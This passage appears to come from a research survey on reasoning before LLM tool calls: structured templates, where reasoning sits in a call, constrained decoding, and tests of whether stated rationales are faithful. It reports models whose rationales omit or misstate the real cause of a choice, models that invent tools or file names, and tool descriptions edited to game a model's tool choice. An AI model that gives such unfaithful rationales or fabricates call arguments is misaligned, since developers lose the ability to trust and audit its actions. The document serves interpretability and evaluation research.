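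The trained models may not rationalise in the same way. When Mistral-7B makes a call after training on ToolGT, it hasn't been shown the correct one, and it writes its reasoning first, so the reasoning can influence the call. The faithfulness tests described later are needed to check whether the call actually depends on the reasoning.

Still, the origin of the examples affects what the models learn to write. Training makes the models more likely to write text that reads like a derivation of the call from the request. Each line of a worked long division follows from the one before, whoever wrote it, but the correct value in a tool call sometimes can't be worked out from the request. In those cases GPT-4o-mini had to make the value look like a reasonable choice, and a model trained on its text learns to do the same.

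Other ways of building training data give the model that writes the reasoning less access to the answer. In *From Failure to Mastery* (2026), one model attempts the task and writes its own reasoning. A second model, which has the correct call, compares it with the failed attempt and writes a hint, under instructions not to give the answer directly. The hint can still reveal a lot, but the first model has to work out the rest of the call itself.

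### The Market Trends example

Dang and colleagues reproduce one ToolGT example in which the correct parameter value could not have come from the request. A user who is thinking of investing asks for "the top market trends in the US". One available tool, Market Trends API, has a required parameter, trend_type, and optional parameters for country and language.

The reasoning begins without trouble. It identifies Market Trends API as the relevant function, selects it, and notes which parameters are required and which have default values. At step 5 it reaches a gap, because the user has not specified a type of trend. The text continues, "I will assume a common type of trend", and settles on MARKET_INDEXES. Step 6 drafts the call:

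```
Market Trends API(trend_type="MARKET_INDEXES", country="us")
```

In step 7, the model then approves the draft on the grounds that trend_type has a value and the country is right. It adds an eighth item, which is not in the template, stating that the call has no errors and fulfils the user's request.

Step 5 shows the reader whether each argument came from the user or was a guess. In the call alone, trend_type and country look equally well founded, although one of them is a guess. A user who asked about top trends might have wanted the day's biggest gainers, and a developer who read step 5 would know to add a clarifying question or a default setting.

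The fixed order should help even more when a developer has thousands of calls to check. The developer could search step 5 of every log for words such as "assume", or have the software hold back any call whose reasoning includes a guess about a required value. If the user in the Lyon example had not named a place, such a search might find an assumption that the user is in Lyon. Free reasoning is much harder to search this way, because a guess could appear anywhere or not at all. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this would save or how many guesses it would miss.

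The approval at step 7 is less useful. It confirms that trend_type has a value, which was never in doubt, but does not check whether the user wanted that value. According to step 5, the request leaves this open, so the statement that the call fulfils the request has little support. Someone who read only the end would be more confident in the call than the evidence justifies.

Approvals like this are probably the norm in ToolGT. GPT-4o-mini had the correct call in its prompt, so its draft at step 6 was usually correct and there was nothing to reject at step 7. The filter then removed most of the cases with errors. The training examples therefore include thousands of checks that end in approval and few, if any, that catch a mistake. Reflection on actual failures might teach models to check better, and Su, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, use structured reflection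 to make tool use more accurate.

The explanation of the guess in step 5, that MARKET_INDEXES is a common type that suits the context, is also doubtful. The value much more likely came from the correct call, which GPT-4o-mini had in its prompt along with an instruction to pretend it didn't. The explanation is therefore probably unfaithful to the process that produced it, even though it is plausible.

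The example also conflicts with its own instructions. The system message instructs the model to point out when a request lacks a required parameter. The model does so in its reasoning, which the user may never see, and then makes the call anyway. Under the Claude template, the model would have had to ask the user for the type unless it could reasonably infer it.

The template has a similar limit in the case of the swapped schemas. In step 1, the model would presumably identify whichever tool was listed first, get_forecast or search_web, as the best fit. A developer comparing the two logs could see that the choice diverged at step 1 and not because of, say, trouble with the date. But the template has no step about list order, and even if it had one, a model that could not detect the effect of order on its choice could not report it.

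### Newer models and longer tasks

Dang and colleagues state that they did not test multi-turn tasks, and nobody appears to have since tried the seven-step template on such tasks or on current models. Researchers have tested other templates and forms of guided reasoning, but they too have mostly measured accuracy.

The closest follow-up, *Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026), tested three small models on single calls. It used 200 BFCL tasks, each with two to four candidate functions, and limited how many tokens of reasoning the models could write before the call. Qwen2.5-7B scored 40.5 per cent with no reasoning, 82.5 per cent with 32 tokens and only 18.0 per cent with 256 tokens. Of these three budgets, 32 tokens was also the best for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Phi-3-mini. With 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than with no reasoning, while Phi-3-mini still did much better.

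Dang and colleagues did not hold the length of the reasoning constant, so part of the template's advantage over free reasoning could come from keeping a model on track for longer, or from stopping it sooner. In Qi's experiments, the Qwen models used every token they were allowed, and longer reasoning often led them away from a function they had correctly selected with a smaller budget. In one weather task, the 1.5B model selected the right function after 32 tokens but produced a made-up function about photosynthesis after 256.

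Qi also tested a two-line template, with one line for the function's name and one for its main arguments. It scored 64.0 per cent with the 1.5B model and 83.0 per cent with the 7B model, which was not significantly better than 32 tokens of free reasoning. Sixteen tokens of free reasoning scored higher, at 71.5 and 84.5 per cent. The template's clearest benefit was that the models never called a function that did not exist. It explains almost nothing about the call, because it names the function and arguments just before the call repeats them. If brief templates are best for accuracy, developers may have to choose between accuracy and reasoning they can inspect.

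Reasoning does not reliably improve tool choice in more recent work either. *ToolSearcher* (2026) describes a system that searches a large collection of tools over several rounds. Adding a written planning step before each round, in both training and use, lowered the system's overall score. Switching on the built-in thinking modes of general-purpose models did not improve their tool choice overall, though it helped in some scenarios.

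The evidence for guided reasoning is stronger in long tasks. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, a "think" tool for writing down its reasoning between other calls. Anthropic tested it on τ-bench, in which a model plays a customer service agent who must follow company policy over a whole conversation. The success rate on airline tasks rose from 37.0 to 57.0 per cent when the model had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about requests. The tool helped less without the examples, so the guidance seems to have mattered. On the easier retail tasks, the tool alone raised the rate from 78.3 to 81.2 per cent.

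Anthropic found no such benefit for single calls or several calls made in parallel, the kind of task Dang and colleagues tested. The two findings may be compatible, since much of the template's gain came from models learning when not to call a tool. Anthropic now recommends Claude's built-in extended thinking over the think tool in most cases. Built-in thinking doesn't follow a fixed list of steps, so a developer who takes this advice can no longer look for the same information in the same place each time.

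A template for single calls also does not cover reasoning from earlier turns, which can matter in long tasks. According to *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026), keeping a model's earlier reasoning in the conversation improves scores on BFCL's multi-turn items by about 2 to 5 per cent for reasoning models. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that its models, which repeat a loop of planning, acting and reflecting, also do better when they keep their earlier reasoning, especially in long searches and software engineering. The reason for a call in the fifth turn may therefore be in the second. A template filled in separately for each call would need a step for earlier reasoning and results, which Detail does not have.

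Ugare and Chandra (*Agentic Code Reasoning*, 2026) tested a template on stronger models in tasks with many steps. Their agents used Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025, and could search a codebase but not run it. In the main task, an agent decided whether two changes to a program would pass and fail the same tests. The template required the agent to state what each change does and trace what would happen in each test before drawing a conclusion.

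On 170 difficult pairs, the template raised Opus's accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 per cent, though the agent took about 2.8 times as many steps. In one case, two changes to the web framework Django seemed to format a year identically. Without the template, the agent assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function. With the template, it searched for the definition and found that Django had its own `format` function, which would have caused an error.

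With Detail, the model mostly describes its own choices, and a reader has no independent way to check those descriptions. Ugare and Chandra's template has the model make claims about the code, such as the file and line where a function is defined, which a reader can check by opening the file. This check doesn't show that the claim produced the agent's answer, but it makes a false claim easier to catch. A similar template for the Lyon question could have the model quote the words in the schema that show a tool can return a forecast for a given date.

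Ugare and Chandra call the completed template a certificate and write that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims", but their own analysis of the remaining errors shows that it still made unsupported claims. In some cases the agent assumed how a function behaved without tracing it, despite the instructions. In others it could not see the source code of an outside library and guessed from the function's name. Ugare and Chandra scored only the final answers, because checking each reasoning step would have required expert review, and they acknowledge that an agent might sometimes reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

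## Where should the reasoning go in a structured call?

The format of a call determines where a model can write the reasoning that a template specifies. For the question about Lyon, the model could explain its choice in ordinary text before the call or in an extra field among the arguments. If the developer has told it to output only a call, it can't explain the choice. The position of the reasoning determines which parts of the call it can have influenced. Position also affects accuracy, though researchers disagree about how much and why.

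### How software enforces a schema

A developer can ask a model to follow a schema or have the software enforce it. Enforcement usually relies on constrained decoding, which Anthropic's *Strict tool use* describes as restricting the model's sampling to outputs that fit the schema. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are valid. Before each token, it sets the probability of every invalid continuation to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, write this as

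p_G(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) · 1[xₜ is valid under G]

where G is the grammar and the last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other.

Suppose the model has just opened the date field and gives a probability of 0.60 to "tomorrow", 0.30 to "2026" and 0.10 to "2025". (Real tokens are often shorter.) The schema requires a date in digits, so the mask removes "tomorrow", and the other two probabilities rise to 0.75 and 0.25. The call will contain a well-formed date, but the mask does not favour 10 March over 9 March, or 2026 over 2025.

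The mask also applies to only one token at a time. If a user asks what time it is in Lyon, the model might start to call get_time, which doesn't exist. The opening "get_" is valid because get_forecast begins the same way, but the grammar then allows only "forecast", so the model produces a valid call to the wrong tool. Some newer methods try to sample from the model's distribution over complete valid outputs, which would weigh get_forecast against search_web as whole names. Lee and colleagues note that doing this exactly is intractable.

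### Why field order matters

Most language models write from left to right. If the model writes a value v first and its reason r afterwards, their joint probability is

p(v, r | x, T) = p(v | x, T) · p(r | x, T, v)

The first factor doesn't contain r, so the reason can't have influenced the value, however sensible it sounds.

The order of reasoning and answer makes a large difference when the task requires working something out. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to give its answer either before or after its reasoning. Answering first lowered its accuracy by up to 67 per cent in relative terms. When it answered first, it got only about 23 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems right.

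Diffusion language models are an exception. They start with fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, keeping the highest-confidence tokens first. The diffusion model LLaDA-8B lost less than 15 per cent of its accuracy when it had to put the answer first. On the hardest arithmetic problems in one test, it settled the answer only after about 203 of 256 steps, even though the answer came first in the text. It still got nearly all of those problems wrong. In such a model, a field's position does not reliably show when the model settled its value.

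Developers do not always control the order of the fields. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, required fields come first, then optional ones, each group in the schema's order. *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, a post on a Google developer forum, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that outputs follow the schema's order, and Gemini's as saying that the default is alphabetical. Alphabetical order would put a field called "think" after "date" and "location", where it could not affect either. Google has since announced, in *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*, that the API keeps the schema's order for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

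### Text before the call

The simplest option is to let the model write ordinary text before it makes the call. It can use as much space as it needs and may decide not to make a call at all. This also works with a strict schema. Anthropic's grammars do not apply to the model's thinking, so a model can think freely and still produce structured output afterwards.

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) gave models 100 hard competition mathematics problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88 per cent when it could write text before calling a tool to submit its answer, and 87 per cent when it wrote only text. GPT-4o also did about equally well either way. GPT-4o-mini called the optional tool on only 8 of the 100 problems.

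As with free reasoning without a template, the drawback is that the reason for a particular argument could be anywhere in the text, or missing.

### A "think" field among the arguments

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, put the reasoning inside the call. They add a parameter called "think" to every tool, and the software removes it before running the function, so the function behaves as before. Complex parameters also get reasoning of their own. A formula scores each parameter from 0 to 1 according to how much it depends on other parameters, how complex its type is and how strict its constraints are. The model must give a reason for any parameter that scores above 0.6. If the date qualified, the Lyon call might look like this:

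```
{"name": "get_forecast",
 "arguments": {
   "think": "The user wants a forecast for one place on one day.",
   "location": "Lyon, France",
   "date": {"think": "Today is 9 March, so tomorrow is 10 March.",
            "value": "2026-03-10"}}}
```

The reason for the date now sits next to the date itself. With r for the "think" text, v for the arguments and C for everything in the context besides the request, Wei and colleagues split the probability in the same way as for any reasoning that precedes a call:

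p(v, r | x, C) = p(r | x, C) · p(v | x, C, r)

When each parameter has its own reason, this becomes

p(r₁, v₁, …, rₙ, vₙ | x, C) = ∏ᵢ p(rᵢ | x, C, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁) · p(vᵢ | x, C, r₁ … rᵢ, v₁ … vᵢ₋₁)

Each value can depend on its own reason, all earlier reasons and all earlier values. (The formula assumes that a reason doesn't depend on earlier values, although a model writing from left to right would have them in its context.)

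The first equation guarantees only that the reasoning comes before the parameter values, although Wei and colleagues write that it "ensures reasoning precedes and informs parameter values". The equation is the chain rule of probability, so it would hold even if the model could fill the "think" field with irrelevant text and make the same call.

Even the order of the fields depends on the software. Wei and colleagues register "think" as an optional parameter. Under Anthropic's ordering rule, it would presumably come after location and date, and the model could leave it out. A developer could fix this by making the field required and listing it first. But Anthropic also warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step thinking may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. On models that may refuse, a "think" field may have to hold a summary, with the fuller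 reasoning elsewhere.

The gains in accuracy are small but consistent. Wei and colleagues tested seven models on ToolBench, a benchmark built on more than 16,000 real web services, and counted a task as passed if the model completed it within ten calls. Every model's average pass rate rose by between 1.7 and 2.5 points. GPT-4o's went from 57.5 to 59.2 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 27.3 to 29.7 per cent.

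Wei and colleagues ran both versions in ReAct, a framework in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, so the baseline already included reasoning. The result therefore shows what the extra fields add to free-text reasoning, not what reasoning adds to a call without any. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, since they refined the description of the "think" field over five rounds using feedback from validation tasks.

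Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare the arguments from the "think" and standard versions on 1,000 cases per model. Overall, it preferred those from the "think" version in 69.6 per cent of cases and those from the standard version in 18.2 per cent. GPT-4o judged whether the arguments were appropriate and complete, so its preferences aren't evidence that the reasoning led to those arguments. Wei and colleagues say the method makes agents easier to debug, but they don't report a test in which anyone debugs one.

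### A forced call

If a developer forces a model to call a tool, the model may have no chance to reason first. When GPT-4o-mini was forced to do so in Fan's tests, it wrote only the arguments. The median response was 328 tokens long, compared with 752 for free text, and accuracy fell from 60 to 10 per cent. The table gives Fan's results, in per cent, for this and other ways of submitting an answer.

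| How the model answers | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text only | 87 | 56 | 60 |
| Free text, with a tool call if the model chooses | 88 | 57 | – |
| Free text, then the solution again as JSON | 84 | 59 | 55 |
| Long JSON schema with fields for reasoning | 53 | 40 | 34 |
| Forced tool call | – | – | 10 |

Most tool calls need far less reasoning than a competition problem, so the fall to 10 per cent is probably close to a worst case. But Qi's experiments suggest that some reasoning helps with ordinary calls too, since 32 tokens of it doubled Qwen2.5-7B's score on BFCL.

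A single field can provide room to reason. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON containing only the answer, it scored 17.0 per cent. With a reasoning field added, it scored 58.7 per cent, slightly more than its 56.3 per cent in free text in the same batch of tests. GPT-4o's low score therefore came mostly from the lack of room to reason rather than from JSON itself.

### What does the format itself cost?

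Fan's long schema lowered accuracy for three of the four models tested, even though it had fields for reasoning. The dispute over such losses goes back to Tam and colleagues' *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024). According to Fan's summary, they found that models reasoned worse when required to use JSON, XML or YAML, and that stricter format requirements did more harm.

In tests by Lee and colleagues, formatting instructions alone lowered the accuracy of six open models by 3.9 points on average, and adding the mask used in constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Many researchers had blamed the mask, which can push a model away from what it would otherwise have written. The tests gave ten models the same instructions with and without the mask, using four formats and problems in mathematics, science and logic. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant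 effect, 36 already showed it without the mask.

Lee and colleagues suggest that asking for a specific format makes models cut their reasoning short. Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71 per cent of about 110,000 pairs, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length had changed most. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2.

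Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored almost as well on average with the formatting instructions as without them. But the mask still hurt GPT-5.4 nano's performance in formats other than JSON. An XML mask lowered its mathematics score by 59 points, and the model sometimes produced valid XML with text such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." in the answer field instead of an answer.

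Fan disputes that recent closed models are immune, arguing that a format hurts performance when the task is near the limit of what the model can do. The evidence for the strongest models is thin. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on a set of competition problems fell from 96.2 to 91.0 per cent when it had to use JSON, but the difference is only seven problems out of 133 and isn't statistically significant. The gap shrank to 2.3 points with extended thinking.

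The two studies agree fairly well on Claude Haiku 4.5, as long as the schema is short or the token limit is high enough for the model to finish. In Lee and colleagues' tests, its mathematics score did not drop. With Fan's long schema, its score fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent, mostly because a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49 per cent of its responses. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought the score to 84.0 per cent, and with a short schema that had one reasoning field, the score did not drop.

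GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 62.3 to 34.3 per cent even though none of its responses hit the limit. When Fan gave it instructions that asked for the same content in prose, it scored 53.7 per cent. About 9 points of the loss can therefore be attributed to the longer instructions and about 19 to the format.

One of Fan's results should lower confidence in the claim that stronger models can handle a long schema. Claude Sonnet 4.6 first scored 93 per cent with the long schema, but only 60 and 63 per cent in later reruns, while its other scores stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the service that runs the model, which outsiders can't check.

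### Valid calls with wrong arguments

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to tool calls, where the constraints serve correctness and not just presentation. Fan did not test constrained decoding. *The Constraint Tax*, by Ray (2026), measures its effect on tool calls directly, though only in very small models. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calls that create a calendar event. It got 91.5 per cent of the calls right when the prompt asked for JSON, but only 48.0 per cent when constrained decoding enforced the same structure.

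Every call was valid in both conditions, so validating them against the schema would have shown no difference. In 102 of the 104 failures under constrained decoding, the only error was the length of the meeting. When one user asked for 30 minutes with Leo, the model got the date, time, attendee and topic right but set the length to 180 minutes. The schema accepted any positive whole number, so the mask allowed 30. Ray's results show where the error is but not why it occurred, and the call contains no reasoning that might help explain it.

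This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that the mask added little. Model size may explain some of the difference. The smallest model they tested, with 3 billion parameters, lost 11.9 points on mathematics when asked for JSON and 22.8 points with both the request and the mask. Constrained decoding can also help small models. In Ray's other tests, it made SmolLM2-1.7B more accurate, because that model often failed to produce usable JSON without it.

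Ray's advice is to "reason free, constrain late". In a small comparison of four models, accuracy was 26.8 per cent with an answer-only schema, 36.5 per cent with a schema that included a rationale field, and 40.7 per cent when the models reasoned freely before formatting the answer. For a small model, a reasoning field therefore recovers much of the lost accuracy, but reasoning outside the schema seems to recover more.

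### The invented file name

A format rule can also prevent a model from reporting a problem. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) describes a model that invented a file name for a tool call under a system prompt that told it to respond with "NO other text". When an automated investigation reran the model without that rule, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

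Karvonen and colleagues chose this example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But the rule could plausibly have this effect, because the model could report the missing file only by breaking the rule, while it could respond in the required form by inventing a name. Anyone reading the log would see a complete call and no sign of a problem.

A forced call with a required field creates the same pressure. If a user asks "Will it rain tomorrow?" without naming a place, and the model has to call get_forecast, it must put something in the location field. The developer could give the model a valid way to show that information is missing by letting that field be empty or adding a tool for asking the user a question. A "think" field might also reveal the guess, as step 5 did in the Market Trends example.

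### When reasoning leads to invented tools

More reasoning does not necessarily make a model better at recognising that it can't do what the user asked. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied tool hallucination, in which a model calls a tool that doesn't exist or uses one unrelated to the request. They wrote requests for 296 tools, then withheld the right tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a weather question.

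The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. One version had to write its reasoning before acting, and the other did not. The table shows each version's hallucination rate as a percentage and its reward on the training task.

| Version | No tools | Irrelevant tool | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
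| Trained without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase in tool hallucination. The two versions had the same training data and settings, but the one that reasoned also learned the task much better, so some of the difference could come from how strongly training had pushed the model towards calling tools. Practice with tools can't fully explain the increase, though, because training the model to reason about school mathematics also made it hallucinate tools more often.

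The effect was smaller in models with a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. With an irrelevant tool, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate from 36.2 to 56.8 per cent. With no tools, the rate rose only from 4.1 to 5.4 per cent, or about four more requests out of 296. The prompt for reasoning models in the irrelevant-tool test also told them to think and then make a call, which did not encourage them to decline.

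These results seem to contradict Dang and colleagues, who found that asking Llama-3.1-8B to think step by step raised its score for recognising whether any function suited a request. But Dang and colleagues only changed the prompt, while Yin and colleagues' largest effects came from training. A model rewarded for reasoning that ends in a call may learn to make one even when no suitable tool exists.

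The problem was hard to undo. Telling the trained model not to use tools it didn't have lowered the rate at which it did so in the test without tools only from 90.2 to 87.5 per cent. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered the rate to 55.8 per cent, but also lowered the reward on the original task from 0.45 to 0.34. Meanwhile, the reasoning version's score on part of BFCL's multi-turn test had risen from 13.6 to 23.5 per cent, so a developer who looked only at that benchmark would have seen an improvement.

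Constrained decoding could stop a model from naming a tool that isn't on the list. But if the model had already begun a call to look up the weather and the list contained only a calculator, the constraint would force it to call the calculator.

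## Does the written reasoning reflect what produced the call?

Reasoning written before a call can influence it, but its position doesn't show that it did. Researchers test for this influence in two ways. A reasoning-edit test changes the written reasoning and checks whether the call changes too. An input-edit test changes the prompt in a way that alters the call, and checks whether the reasoning mentions the prompt change. The first method comes from Lanham and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), and the second from Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). (A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes step by step before its answer.) Both papers study answers to questions, but their methods can be applied to tool calls with little change.

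### Editing the reasoning

Suppose the model wrote this before its call about Lyon:

> The user wants the weather for a particular day. get_forecast accepts a date and search_web does not. Today is 9 March, so tomorrow is 10 March. I will call get_forecast.

A researcher edits the model's written reasoning, leaves the request and schemas unchanged, and lets the model write the call from there.

| Edit | What the model now finds in its context | What to check in the call |
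|---|---|---|
| Truncate | Only the first sentence | Is it still get_forecast for 10 March? |
| Corrupt | "Today is 8 March, so tomorrow is 9 March" | Does the date become 9 March? |
| Paraphrase | The same content in other words | Does anything change? |
| Swap | The case for search_web that the model wrote when the schemas were reversed | Does the tool become search_web? |

The results can differ for the tool and the date. If the call contains 9 March after the corruption, the model took the date from its own reasoning. If it still has 10 March, the model probably worked the date out again from the scaffold, and the written arithmetic didn't affect this call. The paraphrase is a control that keeps the meaning of the reasoning, so if the call changes, the wording itself had an effect.

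Counting changed calls is a coarse measure, and with an open model a researcher can compare probabilities instead. With r for the original reasoning and r′ for the edited version,

effect = p(get_forecast | x, T, r) − p(get_forecast | x, T, r′)

If the probability falls from 0.97 to 0.60, the model will usually make the same call, but the reasoning clearly had some weight.

The swapped paragraph gives reasons for calling search_web and also names it, so the model might just copy the name. Two further edits can separate these influences. One keeps the reasons for calling get_forecast but changes the last sentence to "I will call search_web". The other keeps the last sentence and replaces the reasons. If the call follows the name both times, the reasons had no influence of their own. Dang and colleagues' seven-step template would need this control more than most, because its sixth step is a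 complete draft of the call.

Qi's experiments with token budgets come close to a truncation test on real tool calls. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose by 42 points when it could write 32 tokens of reasoning, so the reasoning must have changed the call on at least 42 per cent of the tasks. Raising the budget from 32 tokens to 256 changed the call on at least 64.5 per cent of the tasks, mostly for the worse. The text before a call therefore matters a great deal for this small model, but it is less clear whether the reasoning in that text matters. Qi's two-line template, with just a function name and the main arguments, did about as well as the 32 tokens of reasoning, so much of the benefit may come from naming a function early.

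If the call does not change, the result is harder to interpret. The right tool for Lyon is fairly obvious, and a model might call get_forecast whatever text came before. That would show that it did not need the reasoning, but the stated reason could still correctly describe how the model chose. A model might also ignore a planted error such as "Today is 8 March" because the scaffold gives the date as 9 March. It might still have relied on the same line when the date was correct.

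A researcher can avoid the second problem by planting a change that nothing else in the prompt contradicts. In the Market Trends example, they could replace the assumed value, MARKET_INDEXES, with another value the schema allows in both step 5 and the draft, or delete the draft and change only step 5. If the call then contained the new value, the written assumption would have determined the argument. But the model did not write the edited text and might never have written it, so these tests measure how the model responds to reasoning placed in its context, which may differ somewhat from how it uses its own reasoning.

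For an agent's longer runs, Shah's replay method would serve, with the researcher altering only the reasoning at the chosen step.

### Editing the input

An input-edit test checks whether editing the input changes the call and, if so, whether the new rationale mentions the edit. Swapping the two schemas changed the call, but the new rationale did not mention the order of the list.

One such pair proves little, because software usually samples each token with some randomness and the model might have switched anyway. Suppose the model calls search_web in 20 of 100 runs when its schema comes second and in 80 of 100 when it comes first. However one matches up the runs, the order must account for at least 60 of those 80 calls. If only 10 of the 80 rationales mention the order, at least 50 calls that depended on it come with a rationale that leaves it out. In general, with a and b for the shares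 of runs that choose the tool before and after the edit, and m for the share that choose it after the edit and cite the edit as a reason,

share of runs with the cause left out ≥ (b − a) − m

Results from outside tool calling suggest that the omission could be common. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an experiment in which Chen and colleagues planted hints in models' prompts. When the models used a hint, their reasoning mentioned it less than 20 per cent of the time.

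The same reasoning can pass one kind of test and fail the other. In the Lyon case, the order of the list may lead the model to write in favour of get_forecast, and that text may then lead it to call the tool. The reasoning would pass a reasoning-edit test, because editing it would change the call, but fail the input-edit test, because it leaves out the order. Another model might write "I will use the first suitable tool on the list" but call that tool whatever it had written. Its reasoning would pass the input-edit test, because it names the real cause, but fail a reasoning-edit test, because it has no effect on the call. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would get one of these cases wrong.

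### Descriptions that win the choice

Tool descriptions are convenient for input edits because a developer can change one sentence without changing the tool. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took BFCL tasks that needed a single tool and added a second tool with the same interface but an edited description. They counted how often a model used each tool correctly, and ran every task with the tools in both orders because order affects the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2 per cent of cases and the one listed second in 13.6 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the one listed second.

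The table shows how often, in per cent, each model used the edited tool and the original. A model could call both, so the two figures can add up to more than 100.

| Addition to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective function, to be called whenever possible | 78.3 against 10.5 | 66.9 against 8.5 |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7 against 18.6 | 47.7 against 27.1 |
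| "Developed by Google." | 66.7 against 46.5 | 37.4 against 37.6 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 47.3 against 41.9 | 46.7 against 29.3 |

With the first of these sentences added, both models used the edited tool more than seven times as often as its twin. Combining several edits raised this to more than eleven times. Faghih and colleagues then compared the edits across ten models, including OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. Every edit they carried over increased use on average, though some increases were tiny. For example, a tool whose description was rewritten in a professional tone had a usage rate of 46.6 per cent, against 44.0 per cent with the original description.

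An accuracy score would show almost none of this. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the two tools correctly in 81.0 per cent of cases when their descriptions were identical, and in 78.9 per cent when one description claimed that its tool was the most effective.

The row about Google shows why a rationale needs testing on the model that wrote it. Adding Google's name to a tool increased GPT-4.1's use of it by 43 per cent relative to its twin without the name, but made no real difference to Qwen. If both models explained a choice by writing that the tool comes from a reputable developer, the explanation would be equally plausible from either. It could be true of GPT-4.1's choice but is very unlikely to be true of Qwen's.

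Usage rates show whether an edit changed the model's choice, which is half of an input-edit test. They also indicate how often the written reasoning would have to mention the edit. Averaged over both orders, GPT-4.1 used each of two identical tools in about 47 per cent of cases. Adding a claim to one tool's description that it was the most effective raised that tool's rate to 78.3 per cent, so the claim changed the outcome in at least 31 per cent of cases. If the model cited the claim as a reason in fewer than 31 per cent of cases, some of its rationales would omit the cause of the choice. A model might well pass this test, because "Its description recommends it for this purpose" is much easier to write than a remark about list order.

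### Interchangeable services

Blankenstein and colleagues measured the same kind of preference among tools from real providers. They built ten groups of five equivalent services and wrote 100 requests for each group. Each request ran five times with the list rotated, so that every service came first once. A model with no preference would choose each service a fifth of the time, and the bias score is the distance from that ideal:

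δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of services and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to service i. If one of five weather services got 60 per cent of the calls and the others got 10 per cent each, δ would be 0.4, meaning that 40 per cent of the calls would have to move to make the shares equal. The same formula gives a score for positions in the list.

The average of the position and provider bias scores ranged from 0.249 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.377 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-4.1 mini. DeepSeek's choices depended mostly on position (0.504, against 0.249 for providers), while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly stronger bias towards particular providers (0.370, against 0.325 for position). An honest explanation of a pick would therefore often have to mention the tool's position in the list for DeepSeek and something about the provider for Claude.

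What drives a model's choice of tool is only partly known. The best predictor was how closely a tool's description matched the wording of the request, and scrambling the description of the most-chosen tool shifted a large part of Gemini's choices (a distance of 0.419 from its earlier distribution). But a linear regression on seven features of the tools explained less than 40 per cent of the variation, and some preference remained even when Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled both names and descriptions.

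One cause lay outside the prompt. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens full of material about one language-identification service, and that service's share of the calls in its group rose from 0.6 to 12.8 per cent. No edit to the prompt would expose this cause. A fully faithful rationale would have to mention the training data, but the model has nothing in its context to cite and no obvious way of knowing about that data.

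The reasoning that the models wrote before their calls could supply the other half of the test. The remark that it often gave no explicit reason for the pick comes from a paragraph on future work and includes no rate, so it needs further study before it can count as a finding. Omitting the reason for picking one of five equivalent services is also a milder fault than the one in the Lyon example, where the claim that search_web has the latest information points the developer to the wrong cause.

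To complete either experiment, researchers would collect the reasoning from matched runs that differ only in one sentence or in the order of the list. When the model's choice changes, a rater who knows about the edit would record whether the rationale cites it, gives a different reason or gives none. The rater judges only what the rationale mentions, not whether it is convincing, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgement is weaker here. The count also needs a baseline, since a model may repeat "actively maintained" simply because it is in the prompt, even in runs where it picks the other tool.

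When the rationale gives a different reason, a second edit can test it. If the model writes that it chose a weather service for its hourly forecasts, the researcher can delete "hourly" from the description. If the choice changes, the stated reason did affect it but wasn't the only thing that did, and if the choice stays the same over many runs, the stated reason probably had little effect.

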